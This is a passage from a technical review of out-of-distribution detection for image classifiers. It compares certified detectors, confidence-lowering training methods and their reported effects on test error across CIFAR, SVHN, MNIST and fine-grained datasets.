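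## Guaranteed low confidence and separate detectors

Low average confidence on outliers doesn't rule out high confidence right beside them. In the experiments of *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure distinguished CIFAR-10 test images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.976. When an attack changed each pixel of the house numbers by at most 0.01, which is hardly visible, the AUROC fell to 0.037. A network trained with ACET, which searches for high-confidence points near outliers during training, still reached 0.880 under the same kind of attack. But any such search can miss the highest confidence near an outlier.

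Guaranteeing low confidence around an outlier requires a proof that confidence stays below some value for every image whose pixels each differ from the outlier's by at most a radius ε. The 2020 paper's training method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), computes an upper bound on confidence over all these images and trains the network to lower that bound. For a photograph of a chimpanzee and a radius of 0.01, one CIFAR-10 network trained this way has a proven bound of 0.227, where the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. Meinke and Hein's density estimates also give a guarantee, but it is useful only far from the data.

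### Interval bounds

GOOD gets its bound from interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network by an interval. Each pixel starts as the interval from x − ε to x + ε. A layer with weights W and constants b then turns the lower and upper ends of its inputs into those of its outputs:

$$\overline{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_+\,\overline{x} + W_-\,\underline{x} + b\right), \qquad \underline{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_+\,\underline{x} + W_-\,\overline{x} + b\right).$$

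$W_+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W_-$ only the negative ones. A positive weight makes its largest contribution when its input is at the upper end of its range, and a negative weight does so when its input is at the lower end.

In a simple example, two pixels a and b are both 0.5, and each can change by up to 0.1. One neuron computes ReLU(a + b) and another computes ReLU(2a), so both range from 0.8 to 1.2. If the logit gap between two classes is 10 × (ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(2a)), interval arithmetic bounds the gap at 10 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 4, which allows a confidence of up to 0.982. But the gap equals 10(b − a), which is at most 2, so confidence can't exceed 0.881. The interval bound is loose because it uses a = 0.6 in the first neuron and a = 0.4 in the second.

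This looseness builds up from layer to layer. Before the ReLU, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If those absolute weights add up to 3 in every neuron, five layers can stretch an interval 243-fold. Training can counter this by shrinking weights throughout the network, but the network also has to distinguish a 4 from a 9 with the same weights. Training can also push a neuron's whole interval below zero, so that the ReLU outputs exactly zero across the region and the width becomes zero. This does little harm to classification if the neuron is still active on real images, which is easier to achieve when the outliers look nothing like them.

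GOOD bounds the difference between every pair of logits. If no difference exceeds g, confidence is at most $1/(1+(K-1)e^{-g})$, so the chimpanzee's limit of 0.227 corresponds to a g of about 0.97. The outlier loss is $\log(1+g^2/2)$. It uses a logarithm because g can start out orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. Training also increases ε and λ gradually to stay stable.

With exact bounds, this loss would not change an ideal classifier's answers, even in a region that contains real images. Giving the more likely class a small lead δ lowers the classification loss in proportion to δ and raises the outlier loss by at most δ²/2 per outlier, so a small enough lead always lowers the total loss. A rise in test error would have to come from loose bounds, limited data or capacity, or how training proceeds.

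### Test error as the bound covers more outliers

GOOD can apply the bound to only some of the outliers. In each batch it sorts the outliers by their bounds, applies the regional loss to a chosen share with the lowest ones, and applies the same loss with ε = 0 to the rest. The outliers came from Tiny Images, which still contains pictures of CIFAR-10's classes after CIFAR's own photographs are removed, so guaranteeing low confidence all around a photograph of a truck would lower the network's confidence on trucks.

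The test errors below follow from the reported accuracies. The radius was 0.3 on MNIST, 0.03 on SVHN and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

| Share of outliers held to the bound | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.6% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 80% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
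| 95% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 9.9% |

The paper concludes that GOOD gives its guarantees with almost no loss in accuracy, and notes that on SVHN the fully bounded network beats every competing method. It did make about 210 fewer mistakes there than plain training. But the 0% network is a better baseline for measuring the effect of the guarantee, because it trains on the same outliers and leaves out only the region around them. Compared with that network, full bounding adds roughly 180 mistakes on SVHN, or 4.4 standard errors by the rough check used earlier.

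On MNIST the error is higher than either baseline. It doubles once a fifth of the outliers are bounded, and it rises from 50 mistakes with 0% bounded to about 130 with all of them bounded. That difference is 6 standard errors, too large to come from the choice of test digits, but the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs. The CIFAR-10 error has no clear trend, and the SVHN error is highest at 20% instead of rising steadily with the share of bounded outliers. Bounding even a few outliers may be enough to force the weights to be small, or these ups and downs may be variation between runs.

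MNIST had by far the largest radius, and its extra test errors came with the greatest benefit. Average confidence on handwritten letters, which were not among the training outliers, was 0.271 with full bounding, against 0.915 with plain training and 0.879 with Outlier Exposure. Average confidence on digits was still 0.984 with full bounding. GOOD therefore lowered confidence much closer to the digits than the earlier noise methods did, where one would expect classification to suffer first. The experiment cannot separate the part of the rise in test error due to this closeness from the part due to loose bounds.

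On CIFAR-10, detection got worse instead. The AUROC against CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.929 at 0% to 0.856 at 80% and to 0.700 at 100%, below the plain network's 0.843. But the AUROC that holds even for the worst change within the radius rose from 0 to 0.542. The network had met the bound partly by becoming less confident on real images too.

If someone started from a good modern classifier and wanted GOOD's guarantee from the classifier itself, the test error would rise a good deal more than the table suggests. Interval bounds are too loose in deep networks, so GOOD needs fairly shallow ones, and the plain network in the table is also shallow. In the follow-up paper described below, a plain ResNet-18 has a CIFAR-10 error of 5.0%, half that of the plain network in the table. When the same researchers retrained GOOD for that paper with other outliers, its error was 12.6% to 13.0%, and their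 attempts on CIFAR-100 never reached 25% accuracy.

### Regions around real images

Guaranteeing that a network gives the right label throughout a region around each real image raises test error far more than guaranteeing low confidence around outliers. The 2020 paper cites interval-bound networks with the former guarantee that have errors of 14.8% on SVHN and 28.8% on CIFAR-10, at radii of 0.01 and about 0.008. An outlier only needs a flat output around it, while real images need different labels in different regions, which may lie close together.

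Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, from Stutz, Hein and Schiele, asks for something in between. Standard adversarial training demands the original label with full certainty for every altered image. The calibrated version demands less certainty the larger the alteration is. For an altered image with label y, the target for class k has the form

$$(1-t)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{t}{K},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, and t rises from 0 to 1 with the size of the alteration. At t = 0.5 and ten classes, the labelled class gets 0.55 and every other class 0.05. The label keeps the highest target until t reaches 1, where all classes tie. If an altered 4 and an altered 9 nearly coincide, standard adversarial training demands two certain and contradictory answers there, while the calibrated version accepts a nearly uniform one. That is a reason to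 expect a lower error on unaltered images than standard adversarial training gives. It is not a reason to expect plain training's error, because the additional targets still act on the weights that classify ordinary images.

### A certified detector next to an ordinary classifier

The weakness of GOOD is that one network has to satisfy the bounds and classify well. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, split the work. A small detector estimates the probability d(x) that an input is a real image, and an ordinary classifier gives class probabilities $s_k(x)$. Their combined system, ProoD, outputs

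$$p_k(x) = d(x)\,s_k(x) + \frac{1-d(x)}{K}.$$

This has the same form as the ideal output under a uniform target, so the top class again can't change as long as d(x) is above zero. A bad detector makes the confidence misleading but leaves the labels alone. (In computer arithmetic a tiny d(x) could round all classes to a tie. Reading the label from the classifier before mixing avoids this.)

The guarantee holds for any classifier. Since $s_k$ is at most 1, confidence is at most $\frac{K-1}{K}d + \frac1K$, where d is now the largest value the detector can take in the region. If interval bounds show that d stays below 0.1, the confidence of a ten-class system can't exceed 0.19. This method bounds only the detector's single output, whereas GOOD has to bound K² logit differences, or 10,000 on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues use a detector with five layers plus pooling, which takes 11 MB of memory,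 compared with 135 MB for the GOOD network.

The detector also removes the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data. Its last layer has only negative weights, and its inputs are ReLU values, which can't be negative. If these values grow as an input moves away from the data, the detector's logit falls without limit, so d tends to 0 and the output tends to uniform. The theorem requires this growth, which Meinke and colleagues found in every case they checked.

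They train the detector first, freeze it, and then train the classifier through the combined formula with a uniform target on outliers. The classifier therefore also learns from outliers, and its test error could differ from a plain network's for that reason. The measured errors were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.99% | 22.62% | 3.66% |
| Outlier Exposure | 5.09% | 22.75% | 2.90% |
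| ProoD | 5.01% | 22.84% | 2.75% |
| ACET | 6.57% | 26.98% | |

Restricted ImageNet has nine groups of animals as classes, and its outliers are the other ImageNet photographs. ProoD makes 2 more mistakes than plain training on CIFAR-10 and 22 more on CIFAR-100, both well within chance. ACET's increases are 4.8 and 7.1 standard errors. ACET had shown no such increase on CIFAR in 2019, when the outliers were noise. Using photographs instead of noise may explain the difference, though the ACET networks were also trained with different code.

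ProoD's guarantee is weaker than its ordinary detection. For telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, its ordinary AUROC is 0.983 and its guaranteed AUROC is 0.533. The guaranteed AUROC is still higher than those of the two retrained GOOD networks, which are 0.349 and 0.434. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC drops to 0.197.

Part of the reason is a setting Δ, which multiplies the detector's odds in favour of "real" by $e^\Delta$. The detector learns from equal numbers of real images and worst-case outliers, so it tends to underestimate the probability that an image is real, which can hurt ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues used Δ = 3 on CIFAR-10, which raises a d of 0.1 to 0.69 and the confidence bound from 0.19 to 0.72. A larger Δ can therefore improve ordinary detection, but it weakens the guarantee. It doesn't change the order of the classes.

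In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) certify detection for any architecture without additional training. Their guarantees hold within a limited overall (Euclidean) distance from an image, while ProoD's limit the change in each pixel, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### Uncertainty in the last layer

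A Bayesian approximation lowers confidence without any outliers. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proposed applying it to the last layer alone in 2020. Instead of one set of last-layer weights, it uses a normal distribution around the trained ones and averages the predictions. For two classes, let m be the average logit gap at x and v its variance. A standard approximation for the averaged probability is

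$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad g = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

The square root is positive, so g has the same sign as m and the predicted class does not change. With two classes, the test error is therefore the same as the original network's.

Far from the data, m and √v both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. Suppose m = 2α and v = α². Confidence rises from 0.84 at α = 1 to 0.959 at α = 10 and never passes 0.961, whereas the original network is practically certain by α = 10. The limit is still far above 0.5. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* makes the same objection, that Bayesian networks aren't guaranteed to reach the best confidence on far-away inputs.

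With more classes, the top class can change. For example, suppose three classes have average logits of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and the third logit is equally likely to be 10 above or 10 below its average. The third class then gets nearly all the probability half the time and almost none otherwise. The average probabilities are about 0.26, 0.24 and 0.50, so the class with the lowest average logit wins. Differences in variance this large would be unusual on ordinary test images, but the formula alone can't guarantee an unchanged error for ten digits.

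### An extra class that wins far away

The 2023 paper's own method, PreLoad, adds a class for "none of these". If G(x) is the vector of features that the network passes to its last layer, the extra class has the logit

$$z_{K+1} = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b,$$

with every feature squared and every entry of w positive. The ordinary logits grow only linearly with the features, so the extra class overtakes them when the features become large.

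An additional logit divides all the original probabilities by the same factor, which keeps their order, but the new class can itself have the highest probability. If the cat image with logits 4, 1 and 0 gets an extra logit of 5, "cat" drops from 0.936 to 0.264, still ahead of dog and horse, and "none of these" gets 0.718. This is a mistake only if the classifier may answer "none of these", and the paper doesn't specify whether its accuracies allow that answer. Training can also reorder the original classes, because it changes the features.

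Averaged over five training runs, the test errors were:

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 22.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% | 22.9% |
| Ordinary extra class | 0.6% | 2.7% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| PreLoad from scratch | 0.5% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 28.1% |
| PreLoad after plain training | 0.5% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 23.2% |

PreLoad barely raises the test error on the digits but raises it by 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 when trained from scratch, even though its settings were chosen for accuracy on validation images. An ordinary extra class also does badly on CIFAR-100. Perhaps the random web photographs used as outliers resemble some of the 100 classes, so the classifier assigns test images from those classes to the extra class. Counting the test images assigned to it would show whether this is the cause.

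Fine-tuning a plain network with PreLoad, instead of training from scratch, avoids most of the increase in test error but loses some of the improvement in detecting strange images. With a threshold that accepts 95% of real test images, PreLoad trained from scratch wrongly accepted 25.9% of strange images on CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned version 39.5% and the plain network 77.2%. Both versions of PreLoad rejected every input that the researchers placed extremely far from the training data.

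In the same table, plain training and Outlier Exposure used the same optimiser, learning rate and weight decay, and their five-run averages are equal to one decimal place on both MNIST and SVHN. The 2020 paper on certified detection also has equal SVHN accuracies for the two, at 95.5%. The earlier 1.2-point jump in SVHN error that Meinke and Hein found with Outlier Exposure is therefore probably not a general effect of lowering confidence on photographs.

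### One network or two

The detector doesn't have to be certified. Bitterwolf and colleagues added one output to a classifier and trained that output to tell real images from outliers. They trained the K class outputs on labelled images alone, so the loss doesn't push those outputs toward low confidence on outliers. The detector's output isn't used to choose the label, and the two tasks affect each other only through the layers they share.

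| Training images, outliers | Plain | Outlier Exposure | Classifier with shared detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OpenImages | 4.84% | 4.94% | 4.72% |
| CIFAR-100, OpenImages | 22.84% | 22.81% | 22.65% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | 5.16% | 4.26% | 3.92% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | 24.04% | 23.27% | 23.48% |
| Restricted ImageNet, other ImageNet classes | 3.66% | 2.90% | 2.41% |

(OpenImages is another large collection of photographs. The plain and Outlier Exposure networks in the Tiny Images rows are those that Hendrycks and colleagues published.)

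The shared detector lowers the test error in all five rows. On CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images, it reduces the number of mistakes by 124, or 4.2 standard errors, which is a larger reduction than Outlier Exposure achieves. Since the shared classifier improves without a low-confidence target, Outlier Exposure's gain more likely comes from the additional photographs than from its low-confidence target.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained detectors as separate networks, and tried combining a plain classifier with the detector half of a shared network. The combinations use the ProoD formula. "Missed" is again the share of strange images that pass a threshold accepting 95% of real ones, averaged over several collections:

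| Class probabilities from | Detector from | CIFAR-10 error | Missed | CIFAR-100 error | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | none | 4.84% | 53.0% | 22.84% | 67.6% |
| Plain network | separate network | 4.84% | 21.4% | 22.84% | 41.9% |
| Plain network | shared network | 4.84% | 16.0% | 22.84% | 33.4% |
| Shared network | same network | 4.72% | 16.1% | 22.65% | 33.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | none | 4.94% | 15.2% | 22.81% | 35.0% |

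Lowering confidence on outliers therefore need not raise the test error. The method in the third row takes its labels from an unmodified plain network, so its test error is necessarily the same as that network's, and it detects outliers about as well as Outlier Exposure. The detector never changes the classifier's weights, so this works for any classifier, even one with little spare capacity.

A separate detector requires a second network, which roughly doubles the computation per image if it is as large as the classifier. A shared detector avoids this extra computation but doesn't guarantee an unchanged test error, although the error fell in these five comparisons. Neither design provides a guarantee about the region around an outlier, which requires a certified detector like ProoD's. In every row of the table, a system that refuses to answer below the threshold also rejects 5% of the real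 test images, many of which it would have labelled correctly, and these refusals are not included in the test error.

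## Experiments that vary the outliers, their weight and the class balance

Training a network to lower its own confidence on outliers, instead of leaving them to a separate detector, has had effects ranging from a small drop in test error to a rise of several percentage points. The studies differ in their outliers, the weight given to them, the targets and the classes, so explaining this range requires experiments that change fewer of these at a time.

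### Outliers close to the known classes

Airliner models look much more alike than frogs and trucks do, and unfamiliar inputs to an airliner classifier may look just like the known ones. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) studied such fine-grained classes in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*. They trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise aircraft models, car models, butterfly species or bird species, and repeated each task with three different selections of known classes. They then fine-tuned every network for ten epochs with web photographs as outliers. They had removed all photographs related to the four subjects, so the outliers were fairly far from the known classes.

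Their own method, MixOE, brings the outliers closer by mixing each one with a labelled image. It either averages the pixels or pastes part of one image into the other. If the labelled image contributes a share m of the mixture, the target for class k is

$$m\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{1-m}{K}.$$

With 90 classes and m = 0.3, the labelled class gets 0.308 and every other class 0.008. Confidence should therefore fall steadily as the image becomes less like a known one, but the labelled class keeps the highest target until nothing of its image is left. The test errors, averaged over the three selections of classes, were:

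| Training | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.4% | 8.2% | 11.0% | 17.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | 10.8% | 8.4% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| MixOE, averaged pixels | 9.5% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| MixOE, pasted parts | 9.9% | 7.1% | 9.9% | 16.5% |

Outlier Exposure raised the error in eight of the twelve comparisons, by 0.3 points on average. Pasting lowered it in all twelve, by about one point. So bringing outliers closer to the known classes doesn't have to raise test error if the target still favours the right class. The softened predictions of Wan and colleagues also favour one class, but that class is the one the network predicted, which can be wrong, whereas MixOE uses the label.

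Low confidence may contribute little to the gain. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that some mixtures act as additional training images, which would help because these datasets have only about 40 to 60 images per class. They also trained networks on mixtures of labelled images alone but do not report those networks' accuracy, so it is unclear how much the outliers contributed. With the larger CIFAR and ImageNet-200 training sets in OpenOOD v1.5, MixOE raised the error by 0.5 to 2.1 points. This fits their suggestion, although the networks and training settings also differed.

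Another experiment used both mixtures of two labelled images and unmixed outliers for training. A half-and-half mixture of two aircraft has a target of 0.5 for each of two classes, while an unmixed outlier has a uniform target. Accuracy fell by up to 10% when some of the mixtures and outliers had very similar features inside the network but these conflicting targets. An ideal classifier could resolve the conflict by averaging the targets, without changing the order of the classes on real images. The loss is therefore more likely to come from limited data, limited capacity or the training process than from the targets themselves.

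### Unlabelled images that may belong to the known classes

People who run a classifier often have many unlabelled images from where it operates, some of known classes and some not. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, use all of these images as outliers. Their method, DCM, fine-tunes a plain network with a uniform target and λ = 0.5, as Outlier Exposure does, but leaves images of known classes in the outlier set.

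They argue that this is harmless for detection because the labelled images cancel the effect on the known classes. With ten classes, when the label is certain, the ideal classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.70 on an image that appears once among the labelled images and once among the outliers. It gives each class 0.10 on an image that appears only among the outliers. The two kinds of image are therefore easy to separate, and the right class still has the highest probability on the first kind.

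Test error rose all the same. In the last two rows of the table below, half of a dataset's classes are known and the other half supply the unknown images:

| Known classes | Network | Plain | DCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 26.1% | 28.8% |
| ImageNet | vision transformer | 20.4% | 21.1% |
| Five classes of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.1% | 6.0% |
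| Fifty classes of CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 21.7% | 28.2% |

(A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of small patches.)

The increases in the first two rows are 3.3 and 4.3 standard errors by the rough check used for the 2019 results. The last two rows are averages over five training runs. The rise of 0.9 points on five classes is within the spread between runs, but the rise of 6.5 points on fifty classes is about eight times its standard error. Lowering the fifty-class network's confidence raised its error without improving detection, as its AUROC went from 0.754 to 0.743.

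Choi and colleagues assume in their proof that every known image among the outliers also appears in the labelled training set, which may explain the gap between theory and result. In practice, most unlabelled images will be new, so the labels can cancel the outlier term only through similar labelled images. A class with few labelled images has fewer similar ones, so its unlabelled images should pull the output towards uniform more strongly.

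The large loss on fifty classes also suggests that outliers from closely related classes raise test error more. With all 100 classes, where the unknown images were house numbers, scenes and other photographs, error rose by only 2.7 points. But the two comparisons used different networks and different numbers of classes, so they don't isolate the effect of closeness.

WOODS (Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2022) also learns from unlabelled mixtures. It protects accuracy by maximising the detection of unknown images while holding the classification error on labelled images under a limit. When Choi and colleagues ran it on the Wide ResNet, the CIFAR-10 error stayed at 5.3% and the CIFAR-100 error rose to 27.3%, an increase less than half as large as DCM's. WOODS was worse than DCM at detection, with a false-alarm rate on CIFAR-100 of 12.9%, compared with 2.6% for DCM and 72.1% for the plain network.

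The limit may not explain all of the improvement. WOODS draws ten labelled images for every unlabelled one, while DCM draws equal numbers, and WOODS also chooses its settings using a validation set that contains unknown images. Training DCM with WOODS's sampling and validation set would show how much the limit itself contributes.

### Replacing a label with a uniform target

The clearest test of the target is a different use of DCM, in which all the outliers are in-distribution. Choi and colleagues ran a plain network on a labelled validation set and collected the images it misclassified. DCM then trains on these images with a uniform target and on the rest with their labels. They also fine-tuned a control network on the whole validation set with the true labels. The two methods have the same labelled images available and differ mainly in the target they use for the misclassified ones.

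| Dataset | Plain | True labels for the mistakes | Uniform target for the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| FMoW | 41.6% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

(Waterbirds shows birds against land or water, and FMoW holds satellite photographs.)

On CIFAR-10, training the classifier to give low confidence on the outliers instead of the right answer raised the test error by 1.5 points, many times the spread between runs. The error was only half a point higher than with plain training, even though every outlier was a real image. On the other two datasets, the choice of target made almost no difference.

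On a fourth dataset, the tissue images of Camelyon17, DCM's reported accuracy of 80.6%, against 98.3% for true labels, can't be right. DCM's accuracy on the 90% of images with the highest confidence is 98.6%, so its accuracy on all images would be 88.7% even if it misclassified the rest. The same 80.6% appears in the results for a mixture of familiar and new hospitals, so it is probably a copying error.

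### The distance to the target and the outlier weight

Two methods can aim at the same uniform output and still treat real images differently. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the cross-entropy on outliers with the sum of absolute differences between each class probability and 1/K. They add a second term that pulls the average confidence on labelled images towards the network's training accuracy:

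$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1\bigl(A_{\text{train}} - \text{average confidence}\bigr)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{\text{outliers}}\sum_k \left|\tfrac1K - p_k\right|.$$

They fine-tuned Wide ResNets with outliers from Tiny Images, adding one term at a time. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.35% | 24.27% |
| Outlier term only | 7.28% | 28.71% |
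| Both terms | 6.14% | 26.86% |

The outlier term alone raised the error by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on CIFAR-100, far more than Outlier Exposure did when Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of network with the same collection. Adding the second term removed more than half of the increase on CIFAR-10 and about two fifths on CIFAR-100. The remaining increase on CIFAR-100 was 2.6 points, or four standard errors by the rough check, although Papadopoulos and colleagues call the remaining increases insignificant.

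The pull of cross-entropy fades as the output approaches uniform, while absolute differences keep pulling until the classes are exactly tied. With two classes and a confidence of p, the derivative with respect to the gap between the logits is p − 1/2 for cross-entropy and 2p(1 − p) for absolute differences. At a confidence of 0.99 these are 0.49 and 0.02, so cross-entropy pulls much harder. At 0.55 they are 0.05 and 0.50, so absolute differences do.

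This removes the guarantee that the ideal classifier keeps its answers where outliers and real images overlap. Let w again be λ times the ratio of the density of outliers to that of real images. For an image whose label is certain, the ideal confidence under absolute differences is 1/(2w) once w exceeds 1/2, and all classes tie when w reaches K/2. For an ambiguous image, the classes tie at a smaller w.

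The weight may also have been much larger than it looks. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose both weights between 0.03 and 0.09, but the printed formula sums over the outliers in a batch instead of averaging. If the code does the same and a batch holds 256 outliers, as in some of their other experiments, a weight of 0.06 on the sum equals a weight of about 15 on the average. An unambiguous CIFAR-10 image would then tie wherever outliers are at least a third as common as real images. Tiny Images contains photographs of CIFAR's classes, so ties may plausibly have caused some mistakes. They can't easily explain the larger loss on CIFAR-100, where an unambiguous image ties only at w = 50.

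Measuring the effect of λ requires training several networks that differ only in λ and reporting the test error of each. Most authors try several values but publish results only for the best one. Choi and colleagues plot results for several values on CIFAR-10 and find 0.5 best, but they use the version of DCM whose outliers are the network's own mistakes. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues tried 0.5, 1 and 5 for Outlier Exposure and chose 1 for all four subjects. They chose 5 for MixOE, and the error still fell, so a large weight does not by itself raise the error.

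They did see harm from a larger weight with energy training, which acts on the number $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ instead of on confidence, pushing this number down on outliers and up on labelled images. They kept the weight at 0.1 because a larger one could lower accuracy, but they give no figures for larger values. Shah's failures with a large λ occurred at a high learning rate. These results don't show whether test error rises gradually with λ or jumps at some value, as in the earlier example with two features.

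### The number of classes and their balance

Outlier training has usually raised test error by more percentage points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. DCM added 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, and the outlier term of Papadopoulos and colleagues added 4.4 and 1.9. Relative to the error without outlier training, however, both methods did more harm on CIFAR-10. DCM increased the number of mistakes by 10% on CIFAR-100 and 21% on CIFAR-10, and the outlier term increased it by 18% and 36%. Only the experiment with held-out classes shows a larger increase with more classes by both measures.

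CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, but also a tenth as many images per class. Training on ten CIFAR-100 classes and then on all 100, with 500 images per class both times, would separate the effects of these two differences. If lowering confidence raises the test error because there are few images per class, the increase should be about as large with ten classes as with 100.

Real image collections are often unbalanced, with thousands of images for some classes and a handful for others. A network may then mistake a rare class for outliers, because images of that class appear in training about as seldom as any particular kind of outlier. Suppose a training set of 10,000 images has 2,000 of dogs and 10 of otters, and each epoch adds 10,000 outliers. If one outlier in 1,000 looks like an otter and another one in 1,000 looks like a dog, each epoch has 10 otter-like outliers for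 10 otters, and 10 dog-like outliers for 2,000 dogs. At λ = 1, w is 1 for otters and 0.005 for dogs. With ten classes, the ideal confidence is 0.55 on an otter and 0.996 on a dog.

The ideal classifier still labels the otter correctly, but a real network has only ten examples to learn from. The outlier term lowers its confidence in that label as often as the labeled examples raise it, so extra mistakes would probably appear among rare classes first. These mistakes could easily go unnoticed in the average test error. If ten of 100 classes are rare and their accuracy drops from 40% to 30%, the error on a test set with equal numbers of each class rises by only one point.

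None of the experiments above varies the class balance or reports accuracy separately for rare classes, so they can't confirm this prediction. A direct test would remove images from some CIFAR-100 classes in steps, train with and without outliers at each step, and report the error on those classes as well as the average.

### Three proposed causes

*Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why outlier training might harm classification and proposes a method, ICE, meant to remove all three.

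They call the first "contradictory gradient". On labelled images, training raises only the logit of the right class. On an outlier, a uniform target raises the logit of every class whose probability is below 1/K. If an outlier's probabilities are 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for horse, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are 0.603, −0.286 and −0.316, so training lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. Energy training has a similar problem on labelled images, where it raises the logits of wrong classes along with the right one.

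The objection to the uniform target is weaker than it sounds because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Raising "dog" and "horse" therefore has the same effect on the outlier's probabilities as lowering "cat" further. To test whether the target's contradiction raises the error, Wu and colleagues replaced the softmax output with separate yes-or-no outputs, which avoid the contradiction. Their CIFAR-10 error was 4.19%, compared with 5.87% for energy training. But separate outputs can help even without outliers, as they did for Shah's apple-leaf classifier.

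The second cause, false likelihood, concerns what a logit measures. Inside the network, the images of a class form a cluster of features. An ordinary logit keeps growing as an input moves past the cluster and away from the other classes, so a distant outlier can get a higher logit than a typical member. ICE uses the distance to the cluster's centre $m_k$ instead:

$$h_k(z) = -(z-m_k)^{\top} A\,(z-m_k),$$

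where z now stands for the features and the matrix A is the same for all classes. This should help detection, but it can hardly change which labels a network is able to give. Multiplying out the formula gives $-z^{\top}Az + 2m_k^{\top}Az - m_k^{\top}Am_k$. The first part is equal for all classes and drops out of the comparison between them, and the rest is an ordinary linear logit. The experiment agrees with the algebra. When Wu and colleagues changed only this layer under energy training, the error went from 5.87% to 6.05%, a difference well within chance.

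Their third cause is distribution shift. A uniform target pulls the features of outliers towards the space between the classes, and on the way they may mix with the features of real images. The network then has to give opposite answers for similar features. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with points that move freely in a plane, and their plots of a trained network's features show outliers gathered in the middle. Neither demonstration measures how many mistakes the mixing causes.

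ICE pushes outliers away from the nearest centre and pulls labelled images towards their own centres. Removing this pull raised its CIFAR-10 error from 3.62% to 9.56%. The ICE paper interprets this as evidence for distribution shift, but without the pull, nothing balances the push, which could also drive the features of real images away from their centres.

The complete method did well:

| Training | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-100, from scratch |
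|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 4.77% | 5.12% | 24.18% |
| Energy training | 4.12% | 5.87% | 24.25% |
| ICE | 3.98% | 3.62% | 22.26% |

Plain training had errors of 4.89% on CIFAR-10 and 23.99% on CIFAR-100. Outlier Exposure from scratch made 23 more mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 19 more on CIFAR-100, each less than one standard error, so it hardly lost any accuracy in these runs. Energy training from scratch made 98 more mistakes than plain training on CIFAR-10, or 3.1 standard errors. ICE from scratch made 127 fewer mistakes than plain training on CIFAR-10 and 173 fewer on CIFAR-100.

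ICE brought the error below that of plain training, so it probably does more than undo the harm of outlier training. Wu and colleagues credit the information in the outliers, but pulling labelled images towards their centres might help even without outliers. Their comparisons don't include a network trained with this pull and no outliers, so the source of the gain is unclear.

### Effects by condition

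The table below gives changes in test error in percentage points, with a plus sign for a higher error. "Isolated" means that little else changed, and "coincided" means that other differences could explain the result. The counts cover only the studies described so far.

| Condition | Change in test error | Studies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers mixed with labelled images | about −1 on fine-grained classes, +0.5 to +2.1 on larger sets | 2 | coincided with extra training images |
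| Contradictory targets on similar features | up to +10 | 1 | coincided with mixing of labelled images |
| Unlabelled images that include known classes | +0.7 to +2.7 | 1 | coincided with adding outliers at all |
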